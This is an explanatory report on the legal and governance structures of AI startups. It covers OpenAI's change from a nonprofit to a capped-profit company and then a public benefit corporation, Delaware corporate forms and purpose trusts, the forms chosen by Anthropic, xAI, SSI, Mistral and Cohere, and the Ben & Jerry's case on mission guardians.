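# For-profit and hybrid company structures among AI startups since OpenAI's commercialization

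## OpenAI's change of form and the legal options for AI companies

The legal form of an artificial intelligence (AI) company determines who picks its directors, whose interests those directors must serve, and whether investors can share in the profits. Most AI startups of recent years are ordinary for-profit corporations, whose directors answer to stockholders and whose legal form includes no public mission. A few of the largest use a hybrid structure. They take money from private investors but also have a legally stated public mission, or a body whose job is to protect one.

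OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best-known hybrid. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, took on investors in 2019 and changed its form again in 2025. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, has a different hybrid structure. Lawyers, investors and AI researchers disagree about whether these structures keep a company careful and public-spirited when that costs it money, as their designers intended.

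### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The founders chose this form because they thought AI might one day match people at almost every intellectual task, and could then do great damage if built or used badly. They wanted a leading laboratory to be free, when that day came, to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business, had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

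Altman, who later became chief executive, defended the nonprofit form in an interview that month by saying, "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders," as quoted by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's later restructuring, cites the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, under which OpenAI exists to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity and not for "the private gain of any person."

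OpenAI's founders underestimated how much they would need to spend. In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) explained that its early staff expected progress to come from the ideas of top researchers and thought large computing clusters would matter less. They changed their minds as it became clear that the most advanced systems would keep using more computing power. By 2019, OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That was more than 70 times the $137 million it had received in cash donations. Cloud companies had also given computing credits and discounts, including $50 million or more each from Microsoft and Google.

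The other expense was staff. Technology startups usually pay people partly in stock, which may become very valuable, but a nonprofit has no stock to give. When OpenAI announced its new structure in March 2019, it said it needed billions of dollars for computing, as well as money to attract and keep talented people. The new structure would offer employees something like a startup's equity (OpenAI, 2019).

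US tax law limits how a charity can raise money. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements 501(c)(3) organizations*, none of a charity's earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. A charity can pay salaries and repay loans, but it cannot sell a share of its future profits, which is what investors in risky startups want.

OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. It was a limited partnership, a business that investors fund and a "general partner" runs, and the nonprofit held the general partner's powers. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors and employees could earn only up to a limit, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. That is a little surprising, since Delaware had for six years offered the public benefit corporation,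 the form OpenAI eventually adopted.

Investors had to accept unusual terms. Every investor, and every employee who took a stake, signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. According to OpenAI, the for-profit still raised more than $100 million in its initial round that year and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

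### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor as a multiple of the amount invested. It set the multiple at 100 for the first round and expected to set lower ones later, as the risk of backing the company fell.

Suppose an investor puts in an amount *I*, the multiple is *m*, and the stake would return a total of *R* without a cap. The investor receives the smaller of *R* and *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit receives any part of *R* above *m* × *I*.

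In an example TechCrunch gave on the day of the announcement, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the $4 billion above the cap. If it would have earned $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites an *Observer* article whose author judged OpenAI's 100-fold cap on investors' returns so high that it might as well not exist. The complaint has some force. If the cap applied to the whole of a $100 million round, those investors could together collect $10 billion before any money went to the nonprofit under the cap. At the time, OpenAI thought it needed about that much to build AGI.

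OpenAI had already replied to this in its announcement, which said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff. The two positions are compatible, because the cap would have made a huge difference to who owned that value if the company transformed the economy, but none if it merely did very well.

Below the cap, though, investors had the same incentive to increase profit as they would have had in any other startup. Any restraint the structure put on the company's ordinary business had to come from the nonprofit's board, which could overrule investors and dismiss the chief executive, as it briefly did with Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no vote on that board, and Fan and Nguyen point out that lead investors in startups normally insist on a seat.

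### The legal forms open to a founder

A corporation's board of directors oversees its business and hires and fires its top executives. Directors owe fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages other people's affairs to act for those people rather than for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its corporate law, describes a duty of loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders without regard to their own interests. It also describes a duty of care, which requires them to get the relevant information before deciding.

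OpenAI formed its present company under Delaware law, which gives directors considerable discretion. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board acted carefully and in good faith.

The table gives the usual position under each arrangement. The last two rows cover arrangements that a founder adds to an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, not complete company forms.

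| Arrangement | Who chooses the directors | Whose interests the directors must serve | Can investors share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Its members, or whoever its founding documents name (often the sitting board) | The nonprofit's stated mission | No |
| Ordinary company | Stockholders, normally with one vote per share | The company and its stockholders | Yes |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders, normally with one vote per share | A balance of stockholders' money, the people the company affects, and a named public benefit | Yes |
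| Nonprofit parent with a for-profit subsidiary | The nonprofit chooses the subsidiary's directors | The mission, at the parent; at the subsidiary, whatever its own form and contracts require | Yes, from the subsidiary |
| Purpose trust that holds shares | Trustees, as far as the trust's shares carry votes | Trustees serve the trust's purpose; the company's form sets its directors' duties | Yes, from the company, but not from the trust |
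| Special voting shares | The holder of those shares, for as many seats as the charter allows | No change from the company's underlying form | Yes |

A nonprofit has no stock, so nobody can buy control of it. It may also have nobody outside the board who can vote for directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*, members elect the governing body by default, but founders can write a different arrangement. In an early email to Musk, which Fan and Nguyen cite, Altman proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" wherever the answer was not obvious. Directors in that position owe their duty to the mission, but it is less clear who would correct them if they misread it.

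In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the board. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors*, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. At a startup, venture capital firms, which invest in young companies in the hope of a very large return, tend to hold a large part of those votes. In the standard deal Fan and Nguyen describe, the firms get board seats and preferred shares, which carry special rights and often pay out before anyone else's. Founders who raise several rounds of funding on these terms can lose control of the company they started.

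The directors of an ordinary company may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so helps the stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent case. A board can still pay for months of safety testing on the ground that an accident would drive away customers or bring lawsuits, and the business judgment rule will normally protect that decision. The board must also keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable, but it cannot give up profit purely to benefit others.

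A public benefit corporation (PBC) removes that obstacle. Delaware created the form in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company that can sell stock and pay dividends. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its charter (or certificate of incorporation, the document that sets a company's purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights) must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit. In July 2026 a Delaware judge ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that he confirmed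 these directors' task differs from that of ordinary directors even when they sell control of the company, because they cannot aim simply at the best price.

The obligation is loose, however. The statute does not specify how much weight each of the three interests gets, so a board that briefly considers the public benefit and then puts financial returns first may well have complied. A director meets the standard if her decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance, and these stockholders also elect the board.

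When a nonprofit parent has a for-profit subsidiary, the parent, rather than outside investors, has the power to appoint the subsidiary's directors. Investors can buy a financial interest in the subsidiary and profit from it, but any profit that reaches the parent must serve its charitable purpose. OpenAI's 2019 arrangement had this structure, and the partnership's contracts also put the OpenAI Charter ahead of investors' returns, which the structure does not require. If the subsidiary is a PBC, its directors balance three interests, while the parent's directors serve only the mission.

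Purpose trusts, which are less familiar, hold property for a purpose instead of for named people. In an ordinary trust, the named people can go to court if the trustees misbehave, and traditional law did not recognize a private trust without such people. Delaware does, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a law firm's summary, and owners have used these trusts to look after collections of cars, guns and manuscripts and to keep control of a business stable. Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, has a purpose trust. Because these trusts have no beneficiaries to take the trustees to court, someone else has to police them. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) allows the trust document to appoint a person to do this.

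The trust document states the trust's purpose and defines the trustees' duties, and its drafters have wide freedom over how to appoint those trustees, as Purpose US's *Understanding the Perpetual Purpose Trust* explains. Such a trust can last indefinitely. It influences an AI company by holding voting shares, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does when it elects part of that company's board, while the company itself builds the AI systems and raises capital. Trustees with no financial stake in the company act as a mission guardian, meaning a financially disinterested person or body that has power over a company and the task of protecting its mission.

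Special voting shares make this possible because they separate voting power from economic ownership. A Delaware charter can give some shares more than one vote each, or let the holders of one class of stock elect particular directors. Founders have mostly used such shares to keep control for themselves. At Meta, insiders' shares carry ten votes each and publicly traded shares carry one. Mark Zuckerberg therefore controlled a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the equity, according to the facts recited in the Delaware court ruling *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024).

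The same device can put a nonprofit in charge. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the special voting rights that let the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit has been called since 2025, appoint every director of the for-profit company while owning about a quarter of it. The shares don't change directors' duties, so a director whom a mission guardian appoints to the board of an ordinary company still has to serve the stockholders.

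### Why AI makes the choice harder

Few founders give much thought to which of these forms suits their company. Two features of AI development make the choice more pressing, but they favor opposite choices.

Cost is one factor in an AI company's choice of legal form. Microsoft's commitments to OpenAI grew to $13.75 billion, much of it in cloud computing, by Fan and Nguyen's account, exceeding the $10 billion estimate of 2019. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. That is about 300 times all the cash OpenAI reported raising in donations. Donations are unlikely to reach that scale, so a developer that wants to stay near the front needs investors, and investors who provide that much money can bargain over the company's form. OpenAI wrote in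 2024 that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness."

The other feature is that much of the possible harm would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, which economists call a negative externality. Laster gives the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap process and a more expensive one that pollutes less. If it chooses the cheap process, the owners keep all of the extra profit, while the surrounding community bears most of the damage.

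The case before Laster tested how far directors of an ordinary company must consider harm to the wider economy. A Meta stockholder argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so a company that profits by harming the economy also harms its own stockholders through their other investments. He concluded that directors should manage Meta with the whole economy in mind. Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, and that founders who want something else can write it into the charter. By the same reasoning, directors could hardly be required to consider harm to people who own no stock in the company.

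The dangers OpenAI listed in 2019 fit this pattern. It worried about machines that pursue wrongly specified goals, malicious people who subvert systems already in use, and an economy that grows out of control without improving people's lives. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's savings, the victim may be neither a customer who can leave nor a stockholder who can vote. Safety research has the reverse problem, because if one company pays to develop a method that makes AI systems safer and then publishes it, its competitors get much of the benefit for free.

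A special legal form may not be the remedy. Regulation and lawsuits can also make a company bear some of the cost of the harm it causes, and where they do so reliably, even directors who care only about profit have a reason to be careful. But a developer often has to decide whether to train or release a system before any harm has occurred, and perhaps before any law covers it. That decision depends a good deal on who sits on the board and who appointed them.

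### OpenAI's form, 2015 to 2025

- December 2015: the founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control.
- October 2024: investors provide $6.6 billion on condition that OpenAI change its structure.
- December 2024: OpenAI announces a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC with ordinary stock.
- October 2025: the for-profit becomes OpenAI Group PBC, ordinary stock replaces capped returns, and the OpenAI Foundation keeps control with a 26% stake.

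## Which AI startups chose which form

The table shows the legal forms that founders of seven other prominent AI companies chose while OpenAI was changing its own. A benefit corporation is Nevada's version of the PBC.

| Company | Founded | First legal form | Latest known form | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Ordinary company (Canada) | Ordinary company | Scale intelligence to serve humanity |
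| Anthropic | 2021 | PBC (Delaware) | PBC, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Inflection | 2022 | PBC | PBC | Improve "human well-being and productivity" |
| xAI | 2023 | Ordinary company (Nevada), then a benefit corporation a month later | Ordinary company since May 2024 | While a benefit corporation, a "material positive impact on society and the environment" |
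| Mistral | 2023 | Ordinary company (France) | Ordinary company | Make advanced AI widely available |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | 2024 | For-profit; no benefit status announced | No change announced | Build superintelligence safely |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | PBC | PBC | Make AI work for each person's needs and goals |

The best evidence of a company's form is its charter. A company must also disclose its structure before it sells shares to the US public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware PBC with the purpose given in the table. The wording of that purpose has changed once. Willison (2026), a software developer who read the company's older charters, found that the purpose in the 2021 version was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity."

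The legal form of a private company is harder to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later, the company was still telling a court that it was one.

A company's name doesn't always show whether it is a PBC either. Anthropic, PBC has the abbreviation in its name, but Thinking Machines Lab Inc. does not, even though Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes it as a PBC too. Safe Superintelligence Inc. and Periodic Labs could therefore be PBCs or not. A former OpenAI vice president and a former Google DeepMind scientist founded Periodic Labs, one of several startups in PYMNTS's *Former OpenAI Employees Launch Their Own Startups*, to apply AI to materials science.

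SSI, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, promises on its website that its work will be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures." In the law review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) reads this as a possible hint of a hybrid structure. The promise is weak evidence of one because it describes SSI's business model, and a company under any legal form can put off selling products if its investors are patient.

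Mission statements are even weaker evidence. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind makes this promise on its website, but it belongs to Google, an ordinary company. Anthropic makes a similar promise in its charter, and its directors have a legal duty to weigh it.

### How rare hybrids are

The Information, a technology news outlet, checked the legal form of the 96 US-incorporated startups in its generative AI database and found that four were nonprofits or benefit corporations. The article is undated but appears to be from around January 2024, judging by its position on the author's page, which would make the count nearly three years old.

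The article names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as outliers. The fourth may have been Inflection, which was also a PBC. Each company accounts for a full percentage point, and xAI's change of status a few months later would have reduced the total to three.

A news outlet selected the 96 companies, so they are not a random sample of startups. The count excludes Mistral and Cohere, which are not American; SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, which did not yet exist; and large companies such as Google and Meta, which are not startups. The method would also miss some hybrids. An ordinary company that gave a mission guardian special voting shares would still count as ordinary, however much power the guardian had.

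None of this makes it likely that hybrids were common. Weiss cites a study of Delaware PBCs by Michael Dorff and colleagues, who found 707 investments in such companies between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital firms made about 50,000 investments in the same period, so PBCs received about 1.4% of them, or slightly less, since some of the 707 came from other kinds of investor. The Information's figure for AI startups is about three times as high. Both figures are very low, but they aren't directly comparable, because Dorff's team counted investments and The Information counted companies, including nonprofits.

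There seems to be no newer count for AI companies. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, comes closest, but it covers all industries. It reports close to 7,000 benefit corporations verified in the public records of 13 jurisdictions. About three quarters were in Colorado and New York, and many of those may be dormant. Of Colorado's 3,057, only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026.

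Delaware publishes no complete list of companies that use the form, though the Grunin Center expects it to be one of the main states where they incorporate. Repeating The Information's count today would require checking the Delaware companies one by one.

Some lawyers have seen a trend toward benefit corporations among AI startups. JD Supra's December 2024 article *From Algorithms to Altruism* called xAI's structure "far from unusual for an AI startup" and part of a growing movement. Its other examples were Anthropic and OpenAI's reported plans to become a benefit corporation. The Information had singled out the same three companies as outliers, and xAI had dropped the status seven months before the article appeared. Because these companies are famous, they can make the form look popular even when few other startups use it.

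### Hybrids among the leading developers

Hybrids are much more common among the companies that build the most capable models, but one has to be careful about which companies those are. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the forms of eight leading developers:

- OpenAI and Anthropic were hybrids.
- xAI had been one and had stopped.
- Google DeepMind and Meta did their AI work inside ordinary companies.
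- The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were for-profit companies too.

Two out of eight is a far higher share than 4 out of 96, but still a minority. *AI Governance*, an essay from the venture capital firm Variant, calls the PBC the form that leading laboratories "now reach for" to signal that their mission comes first, but later acknowledges that only a few of them have adopted it.

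The pattern is strong only among American startups. All three on the institute's list had been hybrids at some point. Inflection and Thinking Machines Lab, which also set out to build advanced models, chose the PBC too.

One explanation is bargaining power. Most startups need money more than investors need them, and a lawyer told The Information that they don't want to put off investors with extra complexity. Weiss argues that only a minority of elite startups are in a position to adopt an unusual structure, and Anthropic's early fundraising shows how atypical such a company can be. The medians below cover all startups raising the same kind of round in the same quarter. Weiss takes the figures from Carta, which manages startups' share records.

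| Round | Date | Anthropic raised | Median startup raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $124 million | $11 million |
| Series B | April 2022 | $580 million | $23 million |
| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | $25 million |

Thinking Machines Lab had even less difficulty raising money. Within about five months of its founding, it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia. According to the newsletter Future Nexus, it reportedly did so without telling prospective investors what it was working on. If so, a public benefit clause was unlikely to deter them.

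The choice of form also depends on the founders and first investors. Founders who believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic are more likely than others to want a legal safeguard, and some also want to build the most advanced systems themselves, so that somebody careful is in the lead. Anthropic found investors who shared this worry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its Series A, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led its Series B. Weiss notes that both were known for their concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and that neither was a conventional early-stage investor.

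On either explanation, the hybrid form did not make these companies leaders. Their founders' reputations already let them raise enormous sums and choose a structure that investors might have refused from anyone else.

### Safety firms and organizations that stayed nonprofit

Some startups work mainly on AI safety. Connor Leahy and two colleagues founded Conjecture, a for-profit company, in London in 2022. They planned to research how to keep AI systems under control and to fund that work by selling products. Irregular tests how AI models might be used in cyberattacks and works with leading developers. In September 2025, it announced $80 million in funding from venture capital firms and other investors. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC).

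Safety work and revenue are easier to reconcile for these firms than for a company that sells the models. But a testing firm's best customers may be the developers whose models it tests. If it reports too many problems, it risks losing the next contract, and it would still depend on the same customers if it became a PBC.

Other organizations have no investors. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 as a nonprofit to keep its research away from commercial pressure. It aims to build AI that makes predictions and explains them but does not pursue goals of its own. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI systems can complete. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, trains language models and publishes them along with their training data.

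LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's first large round. That is enough for a serious research program but far too little to train models on the scale of OpenAI's. Neither METR nor the Allen Institute attempts training on that scale. The experience of all three fits OpenAI's 2019 conclusion that donations would not be enough.

### Did OpenAI's commercialization cause the spread?

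It is partly true that OpenAI's decision to take investors' money led its idealists to leave in protest and found companies with better safeguards, but the evidence differs a good deal from company to company.

*Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) recounts how seven former OpenAI colleagues started the company. One of them, Daniela Amodei, said in an interview quoted by Weiss, "We left OpenAI because of concerns around the direction." She added that they wanted to be sure people used the tools responsibly. In a Japanese article on Anthropic's origins, the journalist Karen Hao (2026) attributes the departure of Daniela's brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, to a deep conflict with Sam Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI.

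Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI because of its direction and its attitude to safety. According to Weiss, it was press reports that connected their departure to how OpenAI balanced safety against profit. The founders are unlikely to have objected to investors as such, since they formed a for-profit company themselves and did not cap its returns.

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. That episode therefore can't have been the reason for the trust, though people often cite it as the reason AI companies need stronger safeguards.

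The other founders with OpenAI connections have been less explicit, at least about legal form:

- **Sutskever (SSI).** Press reports in 2023 put him among the OpenAI directors who worried that Altman was commercializing the technology too quickly, as Feldman and colleagues recount. They add that SSI has the same goal as the safety team he had led at OpenAI. It is reasonable to see SSI as a reaction to OpenAI's commercial turn. It is not, so far as anyone has shown, a case of that turn producing a hybrid.
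- **Mira Murati (Thinking Machines Lab).** She resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024. According to Feldman and colleagues, insiders associated her exit with the company's move toward becoming a for-profit. That is other people's account of her motives, and it concerns why she left, not why her own company became a PBC five months later.
- **Elon Musk (xAI).** He co-founded OpenAI and sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. Fan and Nguyen attribute xAI's original structure, like Anthropic's, to concerns about AI safety. The charter gives little support for this, since the purpose it named was so general that a bakery could have adopted it. Musk's company was also an ordinary one for its first month, which would be odd if the legal form had been the point of founding it.

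xAI's form only slightly resembled OpenAI's. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had no nonprofit parent or profit cap, and OpenAI was not then a benefit corporation. The Decoder, a technology news site, nevertheless wrote at the time that xAI's form mirrored the structure of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The remaining companies in the table came later. Cohere's founders included former Google researchers, and they started the company in 2019, the year OpenAI created its capped-profit company. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Mustafa Suleyman, who first led Inflection, had co-founded DeepMind. All of these founders may have noticed how much money OpenAI raised, but that is not evidence that OpenAI's fundraising determined their companies' legal form.

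A career at OpenAI also doesn't show much by itself. Former employees founded all the startups in PYMNTS's article, and a former OpenAI researcher could raise money easily in 2025 whether she had left in protest or on excellent terms.

OpenAI cannot have caused the spread of the for-profit form among AI startups, because nearly all technology startups were for-profit long before 2019. An AI founder who wanted venture capital would have formed an ordinary company by default.

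Other companies did not copy OpenAI's hybrid structure. None of the seven in the table has a nonprofit parent or a cap on investors' returns. Those that wanted a mission in their legal structure mostly became public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Weiss reports was already relatively popular with technology firms. OpenAI adopted it only in October 2025, after Anthropic, Inflection, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, so if there was any influence, OpenAI probably followed them.

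Many of the people at OpenAI's rivals came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left because they disagreed with it. But the rivals were also responding to the same costs as OpenAI. Anthropic's founders wanted to train large models, and in 2021 they faced the kind of computing bills that had led OpenAI to seek investors in 2019. They would have needed outside money, and a legal form that allowed it, even if OpenAI had remained a charity.

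## The case for an ordinary company

An AI startup that needs outside money can raise it most simply as an ordinary company. Venture capital firms know the structure, and founders don't have to explain what a trustee is or which takes priority when the mission and profits conflict. Few founders write this reasoning down, because an ordinary company is the default, so much of the case for it comes from critics of the alternatives.

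The first argument for an ordinary company is about capital. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard researcher Idan Reiter report that SoftBank made new funding for OpenAI conditional on the end of the capped-profit company. Fried thinks the problem could return when OpenAI sells shares to the public. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he wouldn't be surprised if a disappointing valuation led OpenAI to go back to the state attorneys general and ask for looser terms.

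An unusual structure does not seem to have delayed fundraising for the most famous founders, though. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust already in place. Thinking Machines Lab also raised its first $2 billion quickly as a public benefit corporation. The argument that ordinary companies can raise capital more easily is probably stronger for founders with less bargaining power.

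Another argument is that an ordinary company makes it clear who answers to whom. Stockholders can replace a board that loses their money, and the directors cannot excuse the loss by pointing to a benefit for humanity, as PBC directors can. Fried and Reiter point out that Delaware's statute would let PBC directors give profit a third or a fifth of the weight in their decisions. The clarity of the ordinary form does not help people who are harmed by the company but own no shares. Its defenders would leave their protection to regulators and courts.

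Consulting a mission guardian also takes time. Fried told Gioino that at Anthropic, managers and investors need the agreement of the trust or its directors, which in a fast-moving business "can throw sand in the gears." A supporter of the trust might answer that it is meant to slow some decisions.

### Safe Superintelligence and its chosen investors

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promises to protect its mission but has not publicly named any body to enforce that promise. It has not announced that it is a public benefit corporation, so it may be an ordinary company.

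Safe Superintelligence says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and that its team, investors and business model are all aligned with that goal. The reasoning seems to be that commercial pressure on an AI laboratory comes from its products. Once a company sells a model, it has to keep customers, match competitors and meet deadlines for the next version. A company with nothing to sell avoids these pressures, provided its investors agreed at the start to wait.

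SSI plans to advance its systems' capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Hetzner (2024) noted that SSI did not explain at its launch how investors would earn a return, or whether it had capped their profits as OpenAI had.

Investors have been generous anyway. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a Chinese technology report, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after its founding, at a valuation of $5 billion. It reportedly raised another $2 billion in 2025, when its valuation reached $32 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which expects the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). Press reports put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. SSI still had no revenue, and LinkedIn listed 33 employees.

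SSI turned down Meta's offer to buy the whole company, according to the business website i-SCOOP. This is the best evidence for SSI's claim, because a sale would have given the early investors a quick profit. Meta did hire Daniel Gross, a co-founder who had been running SSI, and Ilya Sutskever replaced him as chief executive.

The arrangement may soon face a harder test. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI, which had raised $7 billion, might be close to showing a first product. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) traced this rumor partly to a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's investors. He had posted about getting access to an important new model without naming its developer. If SSI starts selling a model that falls short of superintelligence, it will have the customers and release dates it set out to avoid.

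SSI's protection also depends on what its investors want. Nvidia sells the chips SSI uses and may have invested for different reasons than someone who cares mainly about safety. Investors with enough votes could lose patience and replace the board, unless SSI's private agreements prevent it. Outsiders can't tell how likely that is, because SSI has published its intentions but not its voting arrangements.

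### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral and Cohere are more conventional. Their founders have talked mainly about what they sell, and neither company is known for arguing publicly about legal form. Mistral has promoted models that anyone can download and presented itself as a European alternative to American developers. Cohere sells to businesses and governments that want to run AI systems on their own data without sending it elsewhere.

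Wanting customers and capital doesn't rule out a benefit charter. France has let companies adopt a legally recognized mission since 2019, so Mistral's founders had that option when they started the company in 2023. xAI dropped its benefit status without a public explanation.

Cohere and Mistral have both found investors as ordinary companies. Cohere raised $500 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion. A month later Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Anthropic's round of February 2026 was more than ten times as large as the two combined. The ordinary form clearly didn't give Mistral and Cohere a decisive advantage, though this doesn't mean Anthropic's legal form attracted the money.

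### The trouble with guardians

The most serious part of the case is the claim that an unaccountable body could destroy the business. Fried and Reiter make this claim about companies that take investors' money and then let self-appointed guardians, who choose their own successors, override those investors for the sake of a mission. Most of their argument doesn't apply to a PBC whose stockholders elect the board, because it has no such guardians.

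A company has a reason to install people who answer to nobody only if it wants to serve society as well as its investors, distrusts directors whom investors choose, and thinks that people who answer to nobody can represent society instead. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals" and doubt that they can do the job reliably.

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can measure profit and pay its directors more when profit rises, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot reward guardians for protecting the mission well. Critics usually conclude that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with stock will all push them toward profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but they use an ice cream company as their main example of how guardians whom nobody can remove may also do too much.

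### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for profit and progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board for its new subsidiary.

Unilever filled two of the 11 seats on Ben & Jerry's board. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could block a license or other use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity.

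For two decades the two sides mostly kept their disputes private. By the board's account, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever dropped the plan when the board objected that it would devastate the local economy.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022. The board wanted to end sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, but the licensee, Avi Zinger, had little choice about selling there because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on location. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel in some other way. The board publicly disowned that promise.

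At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued in the United States, customers brought class actions in Israel, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him ownership of the rights he needed to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, under its Hebrew and Arabic names, for as long as he liked. His contract as a licensee had been about to end, but the directors' attempt to stop the sales led to a settlement that let him continue them permanently.

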